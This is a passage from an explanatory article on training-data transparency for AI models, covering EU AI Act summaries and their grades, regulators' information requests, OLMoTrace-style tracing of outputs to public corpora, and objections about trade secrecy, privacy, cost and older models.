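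The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, meaning whether people can find, understand and act on it. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, while Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The best grades went to small open projects such as those of the French company Pleias. The grades measure how well a provider completed the template, so a high grade doesn't mean that authors can find their works. Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires little detail about licences.

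The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the authorities asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine.

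### Corpora that anyone can search

A few developers, including Ai2 with its OLMo models, publish their training data in full. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces an OLMo model's answers back to that data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the tool splits an answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch that appears verbatim in the training data. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, one match was "Born on March 30, 1968, in".

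The search is fast because the software has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that begins there. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. An author can use the same kind of index to look up one of her own sentences without waiting for the model to reproduce it. If the sentence is distinctive, a match proves that some copy of it is in the data, which no membership test can do.

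Exact matching misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupts the match. A text index also can't search images, so it can find a portrait only by its caption.

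Openness also helps with verification. Choi and colleagues could test their protocol on the Pythia models because the developers had published the exact order of the training data. But a published corpus proves what a developer used only if someone checks the training run, and it can't rule out undeclared runs.

### Secrecy, privacy, cost and older models

Developers object that competitors could copy their choice of data. The Commission partly accepted this, and the template does not require developers to disclose the exact mixture of sources. The objection is a fair reason to withhold the full list, but not to refuse the photographer an answer about her own domain, since a rival would learn almost nothing from it. To prevent a rival from sending thousands of such requests, the developer could require proof that whoever asks controls the domain.

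Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure laws leave the practices and reasons behind a dataset hidden. This matters for opt-outs because a list of domains doesn't show which version of a robots.txt file a developer followed, or why its software ignored a refusal.

Searchable datasets raise a stronger privacy objection than summaries of training data do. If a photographer can search a dataset for her captions, anyone else can search it for a sitter's name and find the sitter's face. Publishing hashes instead of names would not help, because anyone can hash a list of common names and compare the results. A developer could limit searches to people who prove their identity, but it would then have to collect more personal data from them.

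Cost is a weak argument against the summaries, since small projects have written the best ones. However, these projects often work with data they are free to disclose. Cost is a stronger argument against checking training runs, at least for small developers. A regulator could limit these checks to the largest models, or to cases where it already has evidence of a breach.

These methods do little for models that already exist. After training, a developer can't separate mixed data into modules or derive the seed from the data. The AI Act's grace period for older models, which ends in August 2027, also applies to the summaries. Providers may leave gaps in these summaries where they can't reasonably recover the information. Open Future warns in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to prolong the grace period. If a developer trained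 on the photographer's portrait in 2022 and kept no record of it, the developer may state in the summary only that the information is missing.
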